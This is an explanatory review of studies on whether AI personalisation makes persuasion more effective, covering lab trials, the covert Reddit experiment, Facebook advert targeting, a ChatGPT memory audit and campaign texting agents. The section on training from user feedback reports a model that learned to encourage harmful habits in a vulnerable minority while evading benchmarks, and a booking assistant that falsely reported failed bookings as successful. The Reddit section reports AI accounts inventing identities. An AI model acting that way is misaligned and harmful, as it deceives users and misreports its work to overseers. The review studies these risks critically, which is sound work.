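A direct test would have half the participants talk to a chatbot normally and give the other half the replies it had written to a different person with the same starting opinion, edited only enough to make sense. Both groups would read about the same number of words and claims, so any difference in persuasion would come from the chatbot adapting to the individual. None of these experiments included such a comparison.

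The information a chatbot can learn through conversation may also be the most useful for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics affected AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only two did so reliably: participants' starting opinion and how much they already knew about the issue. AI's advantage was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. Part of this gap may arise because people who already agree have less room to move. The study compared persuaders, so it can't show which argument suits which person. But it found no sign that demographic traits matter much, and people tend to reveal their opinions and gaps in knowledge in conversation.

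### Richer profiles and newer models

Salvi and colleagues expect personality traits and moral values to make AI more persuasive than the six demographic facts they gave GPT-4. That remains possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues' nine extra facts included some attitudes, such as trust in AI and the importance of the issue, but no personality scores, purchases or chat histories.

The newest models in those experiments did not clearly use the data better than the older ones. In the last experiment, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, personalisation added an average of 0.57 points, close to the overall figure of 0.43. Newer models had surpassed all three by 2026.

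*Personalized to Persuade* is the closest test of a 2026 model. Participants answered questions about their work or studies and their hobbies, then decided whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against the experts. The tailored version said it would explain the issue in terms of the person's background and used analogies from their job or hobby.

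The plain, untailored assistant changed people's confidence in the experts' assessment most. Tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every version, most people who had first approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant.

Personalisation clearly failed here, but the experiment tested only a narrow kind. The researchers gave every assistant the same pre-written arguments, so tailoring could change only how it explained them. A nurse who fishes might be distracted by an explanation of flood barriers in terms of fishing, but might be persuaded by a different argument about hospitals. The assistant also had to mention the person's background openly, whereas a real persuader could use it without saying so.

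Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested much richer profiles. Some of their 992 participants talked to a model that had a summary of a long survey about their personality, habits and life events, and others to a model with memory of their earlier conversations. But the conversations were about relationship advice, and the researchers measured closeness, reliance and willingness to share information, not whether the model could move people towards a position it had been told to promote.

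Two other 2026 studies used strong models. The debaters' opponents included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the petition experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither study compared personalised conversations with generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the petition paper that such comparisons may come out differently when researchers measure actions instead of opinions. In their experiments, how much people said they had learned from a conversation correlated strongly with its effect on their opinions (r = 0.87) but not with its effect on signing (r = −0.15). If facts do less to make people act, a profile might contribute more, for instance by revealing what would prompt a supporter to sign today.

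## Field experiments and audits of deployed systems

In the experiments on AI persuasion so far, participants knew they were in a study, and most took part for money. In everyday life, people can scroll past a message, and a company's software often decides who sees it. Field experiments test messages under these conditions. Audits record what a deployed system such as ChatGPT gives its real users.

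### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". The researchers, who asked not to be identified, described their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

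The experiment joined attribute inference to persuasion in one largely automated process:

1. A model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to get a generic, personalised or "community aligned" reply.
3. If the reply was to be personalised, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
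4. Language models drafted 16 replies. They always saw the post itself, and for personalised replies they also saw the five inferred attributes.
5. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised replies. The community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

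| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These figures cover 478 posts. If the researchers divided them equally, each type of AI reply went to about 159 posts, and the gap between personalised and generic replies comes from about two of them (29 deltas against 27). The standard error of the gap is

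√(0.180 × 0.820/159 + 0.168 × 0.832/159) = 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of personalisation therefore runs from about −7 to 9.5 points. Personalisation could have made the replies considerably worse, or raised their success rate by half.

An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if personalised replies succeeded about 30% of the time. Detecting a true gain of 1.2 points with the same reliability would take about 15,700 posts of each type. Collecting that many at the experiment's pace of 478 usable posts in four months would take about 22 years, even without any community-aligned replies.

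The abstract also reports no check on whether the inferred attributes were correct. Models can infer age and sex well from long Reddit histories, but the personalised replies also relied on ethnicity and politics, and some posters may have revealed little about either. If many of the profiles were wrong, the small gap is weak evidence of how much accurate ones would add.

Generic replies were also partly tailored to the reader, because people on r/ChangeMyView explain their reasons when they post. In the abstract's example, someone who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects argues that voters would approve this more readily than a general raise. A model can answer that argument without knowing the writer's age.

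### Why did the AI replies do so well?

Even generic AI replies, written without a profile, won deltas about six times as often as human comments. This comparison wasn't randomised, unlike the one between types of AI reply. The human figure averages over everyone who commented, including people who put in little effort, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. Generic replies still ranked above about 98% of individual users who commented often. The result also held after the researchers allowed for how quickly the AI had replied.

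A bigger problem is that the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded 583 that later disappeared from the forum. If the missing posts were spread evenly across the types of reply and each counted as a failure, the success rate of personalised replies would drop from 18% to about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, but a fair comparison depends on how many human comments were on posts that later disappeared. The missing posts could also have distorted the comparison between personalised and generic replies if one type made people more likely to delete their posts.

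Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* criticises the experiment for not controlling for deleted posts, bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. A delta is a public act, which makes it better evidence of persuasion than a rating of how persuasive a comment seems. But people also award deltas when they change their minds about part of an argument, and nobody asked these posters weeks later what they believed.

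The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. They used a language model to label the comments and found that the accounts claimed some identity or personal experience in 43% of them. One account claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts.

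Invented personal experience may have made the replies more persuasive, and inventing it requires no information about the reader. A profile of the reader could still help a model choose whom to impersonate, such as a fellow veteran. We can't tell from the released comments whether this happened, because the personalised ones aren't labelled.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46% of the comments referred to somebody's identity, but these comments didn't necessarily use a profile. The label covered phrases that a model could have taken from the post, such as "teenagers" in a reply about teenagers' mental health.

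### Consent and the fate of the paper

The people the researchers tried to persuade had not agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In a public post on 26 April 2025, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that it would have refused permission, and listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

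The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that the topic's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

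The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not binding. The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

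The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the value of its findings, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company considered legal action.

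According to the abstract, users of the forum never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Both could be true, since a platform can use signals that readers can't see. Without a full paper or data labelled by type of reply, outsiders can't check the numbers that matter most for the debate about profiling.

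### Facebook adverts and the problem of delivery

Adverts reach far more people than Reddit replies, so experiments with them can in principle detect much smaller effects. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers couldn't give everyone a personality test, so they used Facebook likes instead. According to an article from Cambridge Judge Business School (2017), people who liked "Socialising" tended to be extraverted, while those who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

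The researchers aimed adverts at groups of users with such likes. In one experiment, an online beauty retailer had some adverts designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and each group saw both kinds. Across the three experiments, adverts that matched people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised adverts.

These figures measure behaviour, which most later experiments with language models do not. But "up to" means these are the best results, and both figures are relative. If one person in 10,000 normally buys a product, a 50% increase adds one buyer for every 20,000 people who see the advert.

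Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to adverts. Facebook tries to show each advert to people who are likely to respond to it, so two adverts may reach different kinds of people. The same person may also see both adverts.

This can make equally good adverts look very different. Suppose a city runs two adverts for its tram line. Half of the platform's users like trams and click on either advert 10% of the time, while the other half click on either 2% of the time. The platform's software happens to show the first advert mostly to people who like trams, who make up 80% of its viewers, but only 50% of the second advert's viewers. The click rates are then:

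- First advert: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%
- Second advert: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

The first advert gets 40% more clicks, although nobody would respond differently to the two.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that advert delivery can distort field studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their results, mainly because matching had helped in several studies with different methods. If the delivery software had found keener viewers for one version, that version should have done better with both extraverts and introverts. To make matching appear to help, the software would have had to find keener viewers for the extraverted advert among extraverts and for the introverted advert among introverts.

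That defence is reasonable, but software that predicts who will respond to which advert might do this. In another criticism, *Psychological targeting* (Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman, 2018) argued that the findings counted against the case for psychological targeting. The experiments are fairly good evidence that matched adverts performed better as Facebook delivered them, and weaker evidence that the same person was more likely to buy after seeing a matched advert.

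Later testing tools have the same problem. Platforms now offer A/B tests, which split an audience at random between two adverts so that nobody sees both, but the software still chooses whom to show each advert to within its half. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that this makes it impossible to separate an advert's effect from the effect of who sees it. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using these tests if they only want to predict which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings, though the tests can't show why it does best.

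### AI-written adverts in real delivery

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran personalised adverts by language models on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The adverts promoted a Guardian article to four groups in the UK: women, men, people aged 18–24 and people aged 55 or over. The models personalised the text in one of three ways:

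- They changed the tone, for example by addressing the group directly or using livelier language for young people.
- They added themes that the article didn't contain, such as nostalgia for older people.
- They picked out details of the article that might suit the group.

Each group's test also included a generic advert and one with a picture but no text. Meta's A/B testing tool showed each advert to between about 480 and 820 people. The table gives the percentage who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each advert.

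| Advert | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 26 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Generic | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Personalised tone | 27 | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Added themes | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| Selected details | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that personalisation did not significantly improve engagement. But their statistical model used the advert with no text as its baseline, so it doesn't directly test personalised adverts against the generic one. With the four groups weighted equally, engagement averaged 22.1% for the personalised adverts and 20.5% for the generic advert. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.6 percentage points is roughly −0.3 to 3.4, so a modest benefit remains possible.

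Some groups showed larger differences than the averages. Adverts with a personalised tone did 6 points better than the generic advert among women and among young people, but 5 points worse among older people. Each difference has a p-value below 0.02, and three such results in 12 comparisons are more than chance would usually produce. But the generic advert may have been weak for women, since the picture alone did as well as most of the personalised adverts. Meta's software also chose who saw each version, so El Fraihi and colleagues don't treat any of the differences as the effect of the wording on individuals.

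The advert with no text averaged 21%, about the same as the others, so the wording had little overall effect. The test is therefore a poor guide to how much personalisation adds to a persuasive message. Liking or saving an advert for a newspaper article is also very different from changing one's mind.

The researchers also surveyed 800 people outside the platform, 200 from each group. Men, women and young people most often found the generic advert the most appealing, with 37% to 42% choosing it over three personalised ones. Older people most often preferred the advert with added themes, but chose the one with a personalised tone when asked what would appeal to others like them. That advert got the least engagement of any worded advert in their age group.

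### Wording also changes who sees an advert

In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues ran the adverts without choosing an audience. Meta's software could show them to any adult user in the UK, so differences in who saw them came from the software's response to the text. The researchers ran 30 copies of each advert to even out chance variation.

When the advert had no text, about 63% of the people who saw it were men. This fell to 54% when the tone was personalised for women. Details selected for young people raised the share of viewers aged 18–24 from 41% to 49%. This supports the objection of Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, since changing only the words of an advert changed who saw it.

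The method failed for older people. They made up 14% of viewers when there was no text, but only 8% when the advert had a tone or themes meant for them. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that if the software already rates an article as unsuitable for a group, adding cues about that group may reduce the number of people who see the advert overall, or the number of intended viewers who see it.

Personalised adverts also tended to cost less per interaction. For young people, the advert with a personalised tone cost €0.10 and the generic one cost €0.13. An advertiser could therefore save money by personalising adverts even if the wording didn't make any individual more likely to respond.

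### Does ChatGPT's memory change its political answers?

Even without an advertiser, ChatGPT can personalise its answers, including those about elections, by drawing on what it has stored from past conversations. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited the answers that 160 Americans got from their own accounts. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

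Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same kinds of questions for everyone. Some were about candidates' positions, tariffs or local rallies. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much its answers vary when the memory setting stays the same.

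Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They received the four answers in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (p < 0.05), or slightly less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. In 19% of comparisons, turning memory on shifted the rating towards the user's party by a point or more, and in 14% it shifted the rating away by that much. The two answers differed by less than a point in the remaining two-thirds or so of cases.

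The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, and the Republican figure was not statistically significant on its own. The share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, a measure that didn't depend on the AI judges, fell from 56% to 48% for Democrats when memory was on. For Republicans the change was small and unclear.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The political leaning of the websites ChatGPT cited didn't change noticeably, nor did its tone about each candidate. The researchers think the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

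The Princeton CITP study is evidence that ChatGPT adapts its answers to people's politics, but it did not test whether those answers changed anyone's opinion or vote. The answers shifted in opposite directions for the two parties' supporters, which would, if anything, reinforce what they already believed. A system steering people towards one candidate would shift both groups' answers the same way. To test for reinforcement, researchers could randomly assign people to use ChatGPT with memory on or off for several weeks and then compare their political views.

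The audit doesn't establish that ChatGPT inferred anyone's party, either. The researchers never gave it participants' survey answers, but some participants may have told it their politics in earlier conversations. Others may have mentioned a job or a church that made one emphasis in its answers more likely than another. The comparison may also underestimate personalisation as a whole, because a chatbot often still has access to a user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

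Princeton CITP describes the analysis as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The results for individual question types are the least certain. Democrats' answers moved most on voting advice (0.24 standard deviations) and Republicans' on local news (0.31), but with 160 people and several question types, some large differences are likely to arise by chance.

### What campaigns learn from text conversations

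Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used chatbots that were openly meant to influence voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that text voters, answer their questions using material the campaign supplies and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says his company trained its agent in deep canvassing, which involves listening at length and then relating a voter's experiences to the campaign's cause. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

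The agents also turn conversations into profiles. Tom Carroll, founder of Convos.ai, says its system scores each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again, and they can also read the conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he had personally phoned voters whom the system rated as strongly opposed to him.

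People can reveal a lot in these exchanges. Santalucia recalls a woman who, after more than half an hour, described coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. The agent had identified itself as a digital assistant at the start, but voters who know they are texting a machine may not realise that campaign staff can read the transcript.

Few people reply, which limits what the agents can achieve. Vector sent over three million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%. Parsi's campaign got about 400 from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%. If each of Vector's conversations moved a voter by 3 points on a 100-point scale, as the chatbots did in the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the average effect on everyone texted would be less than 0.04 points. Personalising the conversations would barely change that figure even if it made them much more persuasive,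 while a first text that doubled the reply rate could double it.

### Adverts based on chats

Companies that run chatbots don't have this problem, because their users start the conversation. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would begin using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive topics such as religion, health or politics to choose adverts.

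When OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said it would match them to conversations but would not share the conversations with advertisers or let adverts influence ChatGPT's answers. These are the companies' own descriptions of their systems, and checking them would require an audit like Princeton's.

Both companies describe using chats to choose which adverts a person sees. This requires very little inference, because someone who asks which boots to buy for a hiking trip has already told the company what an advertiser most wants to know. The promise to keep adverts out of the answers may matter more than the limits on data, since the chatbots in the e-book experiment steered people's choices without a profile of them.

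## Choosing whom to influence, and personalised contact over time

In most experiments so far, researchers tried to persuade everyone, so a profile could only change what the message said. A campaign with limited money also has to decide whom to approach, and a profile could be more useful for that decision. Suppose the tram campaign can reach only half the residents and has only the faster-journeys leaflet, which moves commuters by 8 points and retired people by 4. If it picks residents at random, the leaflet moves them by 6 points on average. If it picks only commuters, the average is 8, so the profile adds 2 points per person reached, twice what it added when used to choose between leaflets. With profiles that are right 76% of the time, choosing the audience still adds about 1 point, while choosing the leaflet adds 0.4.

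A chatbot doesn't have to approach anyone to select an audience. It can behave differently with some of the people who already use it.

### Training that singles out a minority

Chatbot companies can train models on the thumbs-up ratings that users give to replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward bad advice. All the users were simulated. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, in repeated rounds:

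1. They took opening messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, such as one from a man who wants to quit smoking but fears losing his edge at work.
2. The model in training replied.
3. Another copy of Llama 3 8B, told to take the user's point of view, rated the reply from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to write more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst.

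In the experiment on targeting, the model played a therapist, and users described problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful habit. Each conversation started with notes, similar to ChatGPT's memory, giving the user's name, age, job, history and character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions.

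Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one transcript, a model trained on this kind of feedback told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to sell medicine from work was clever.

A profile is especially valuable here because a reply that pleases a gameable user displeases the others, so no single way of replying gets the highest ratings from everyone. Political arguments seem different, since the same ones tend to work on most people.

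Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity missed the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but it sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In a separate experiment, a ticket-booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

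### How the model told users apart

Targeting is easy when the notes describe someone as gullible, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. A clue therefore doesn't need to make psychological sense, as long as it reliably predicts which users will reward which behaviour.

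In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

This weak evidence would be much less useful if gameable users were rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises approval on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the model needs a clue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A few lines of conversation might not provide one, but stored notes about the user's character could, so a stored profile is most useful when the group to be found is small.

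### Why simulated people are easy to profile

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' notes to match how those users would rate replies, so the notes were always reliable. Real profiles are less reliable, because a person who seems trusting may reject bad advice and an independent person may welcome it. The therapy experiment also measured a simulated user's approval, not whether anyone's beliefs or behaviour changed.

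The researchers reasonably argue that the result matters even if only a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies, but the model must also be able to recognise those users.

Simulations can easily exaggerate how much a profile helps a persuader. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten language models tried to persuade simulated people, played by another model from written profiles. Showing the persuader the profile raised its persuasion score by an average of 18%. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with real people, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by about 5%. The two figures use different scales, but one would expect a larger gain in simulation, because a simulated person has been told to behave as the profile describes, while a profile only partly predicts what a real person will do.

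Han and colleagues also compared their simulations with real people. Five people took part in 50 conversations, and simulated versions of them then debated the same topics with the same model. The persuasion scores from the two sets correlated at only about 0.45. This small test is weak evidence that simulated responses to profiles match real ones.

### Ratings from real users

Two later studies used feedback from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to favourably rate conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that relying on the AI might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. This supports the assumption that some people reward replies that may be bad for them. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and the same users might have liked a more careful reply just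 as much.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chat models already in public use. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common, so training on those ratings would encourage flattery. The predictions also depended on the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, instead of the quality of the reply. The developers still used the predictions to help rank candidate replies.

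Neither study tested whether a model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently. An auditor could test this by sending the same request from accounts whose histories suggest different levels of dependence on the chatbot. Scores averaged across all users could easily hide such a difference, as they did in the simulation.

### Five days of relationship advice

A profile might also increase influence slowly, by making people feel closer to a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested several parts of this idea in a trial published in 2026. Their 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

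- The control version remembered nothing from earlier days.
- The memory version received summaries of the person's previous conversations.
- The survey version received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire.

Participants in the memory and survey groups rated their chatbots as much more personalised. The table shows day-to-day changes separately from the effects of personalisation. Changes are in points on each measure's own scale, except for disclosures, which are counts per conversation.

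| Outcome | Change with each further day | Difference with memory | Difference with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None detected | None detected |
| Self-rated depth of conversation | +0.11 | None detected | None detected |
| Disclosures counted in messages | +0.16 | Rose by a further 0.10 a day | None detected |
| Willingness to follow advice | +0.08 | 0.34 lower on day one | 0.39 lower on day one, then rose faster |

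Closeness rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Averaged over the five days, it was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Participants also came to see all three chatbots as more competent and useful, again at similar rates.

The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the change over time. Everyone had five conversations, so there was no group with fewer conversations for comparison. Some of the rise in closeness could come from the new topic each day or from answering the same questions repeatedly. About 10% of people who started the trial dropped out, and those who stayed may have been those warming to the chatbot.

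Personalisation initially made people less willing to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know too much about them too soon. But on the first day the memory version had no stored information about users and differed from the control only in its instructions, so the way it tried to personalise may have put people off. By the fifth day, both personalised groups were still roughly 0.2 points below the control group.

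### Reliance and asking people for advice

After the final conversation, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with the help of AI suggestions. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions, so the trial found no sign that personalisation made people over-rely on AI. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average (p = 0.027). Accepting good suggestions isn't over-reliance, however, and this result came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the many outcomes tested.

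Personalisation didn't change how comfortable people felt asking a chatbot for advice. By the end of the trial, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. The chatbot's lead over experts was 0.66 points in the control group, and 0.30 points smaller in the survey group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. If so, giving a chatbot more data doesn't necessarily draw people away from human advisers.

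The trial had about 330 people per group and lasted only five days, so it could have missed small or slow effects. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, likewise found that giving a chatbot access to past conversations didn't affect people's social and emotional health, though it did make them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

### Following advice without trusting it more

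People may also follow a system's advice without feeling closer to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present this ranking as its own judgment.

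They varied two kinds of personalisation independently. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's Big Five scores. Context-based personalisation tied the arguments to the participant's age, job, income, household and values. For example, the AI might tell someone who valued security that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

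| Form of personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Context | 35.0% | 59.2% |

Context had a clearly significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but style did not. Context also moved people further towards the AI's ranking. Participants moved an average of 1.48 points closer with context and 0.98 without it, on a scale where the distance between two rankings can be 0, 2 or 4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 0.9.

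Context made no detectable difference to how trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct people thought the AI was, but people said the AI had influenced them more with context than without it. People who had initially disagreed with the AI moved further, partly because they had more room to move.

This is some of the best evidence that a profile can increase influence. The AI was defending a stock ranking that had nothing to do with each person, so their agreement can't be explained by good advice about which stocks suited them. The personal details made an arbitrary recommendation more convincing.

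The effect looks weaker on another measure from the same experiment, in which participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. The conversation widened the gap between the AI's top and bottom choices by 27.6 points with context and 27.4 without it. Context seems to have changed the order in which people listed the stocks without changing how much they wanted to buy them. Rahman and colleagues also did not test an AI that used somebody else's details, so personal attention might have worked even with a wrong profile.

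The result still seems to conflict with *Personalized to Persuade*, where GPT-5.4 was less persuasive when it explained a flood barrier in terms of someone's job or hobby. The likely reason for the difference is that someone's age and income affect how they should invest, while their hobby is irrelevant to a flood barrier. This would also explain why tailoring the style had so little effect in the stock experiment.

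In the flood-barrier experiment, neither tailoring nor a warmer tone had a detectable effect on whether people followed the assistant over the experts. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly had less confidence in the assistant's competence but relied on it more. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is influencing them.

In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues also found signs that less experienced investors were more easily influenced. If this holds up, a seller could use a profile to find inexperienced investors even if personalising the pitch added little.

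### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Someone's job and personality change slowly, but a persuader might do better by choosing the right moment or tone. *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 study, tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn and adapted its replies. Participants learned about this only halfway through the study.

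Before they knew, participants rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all conversations, they moved 0.57 points further towards its position (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

A shift of 0.57 points is almost a tenth of the scale's length. That is far more than personalisation added in the large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and it is probably an overestimate because it comes from only 24 people.

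The experiment also can't show that the body signals were responsible. The model received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, but only when it also received the measurements. The adapting chatbot asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% of replies written without the measurements. It may have been more persuasive because it sounded more confident.

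In a preliminary test, judges almost always saw signs that a reply had adapted to emotion when the model had both the signals and the instructions, compared with 15% of judgments when it had only the instructions. So the signals changed the replies, but nobody checked whether the model had read the person's feelings correctly. Giving the model a different person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would test whether accurate sensing matters.

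After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Opinions showed no comparable change. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so the advantage may have shrunk because participants knew about the sensing or because they had already been through two debates.

### Does personalisation feed itself?

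A common fear about chatbots that remember their users is that personalisation might lead people to reveal more, which would improve the profile and make the chatbot more persuasive. People might then return more often and reveal still more. These studies are relevant to that fear, but none of the experiments tested the whole loop.

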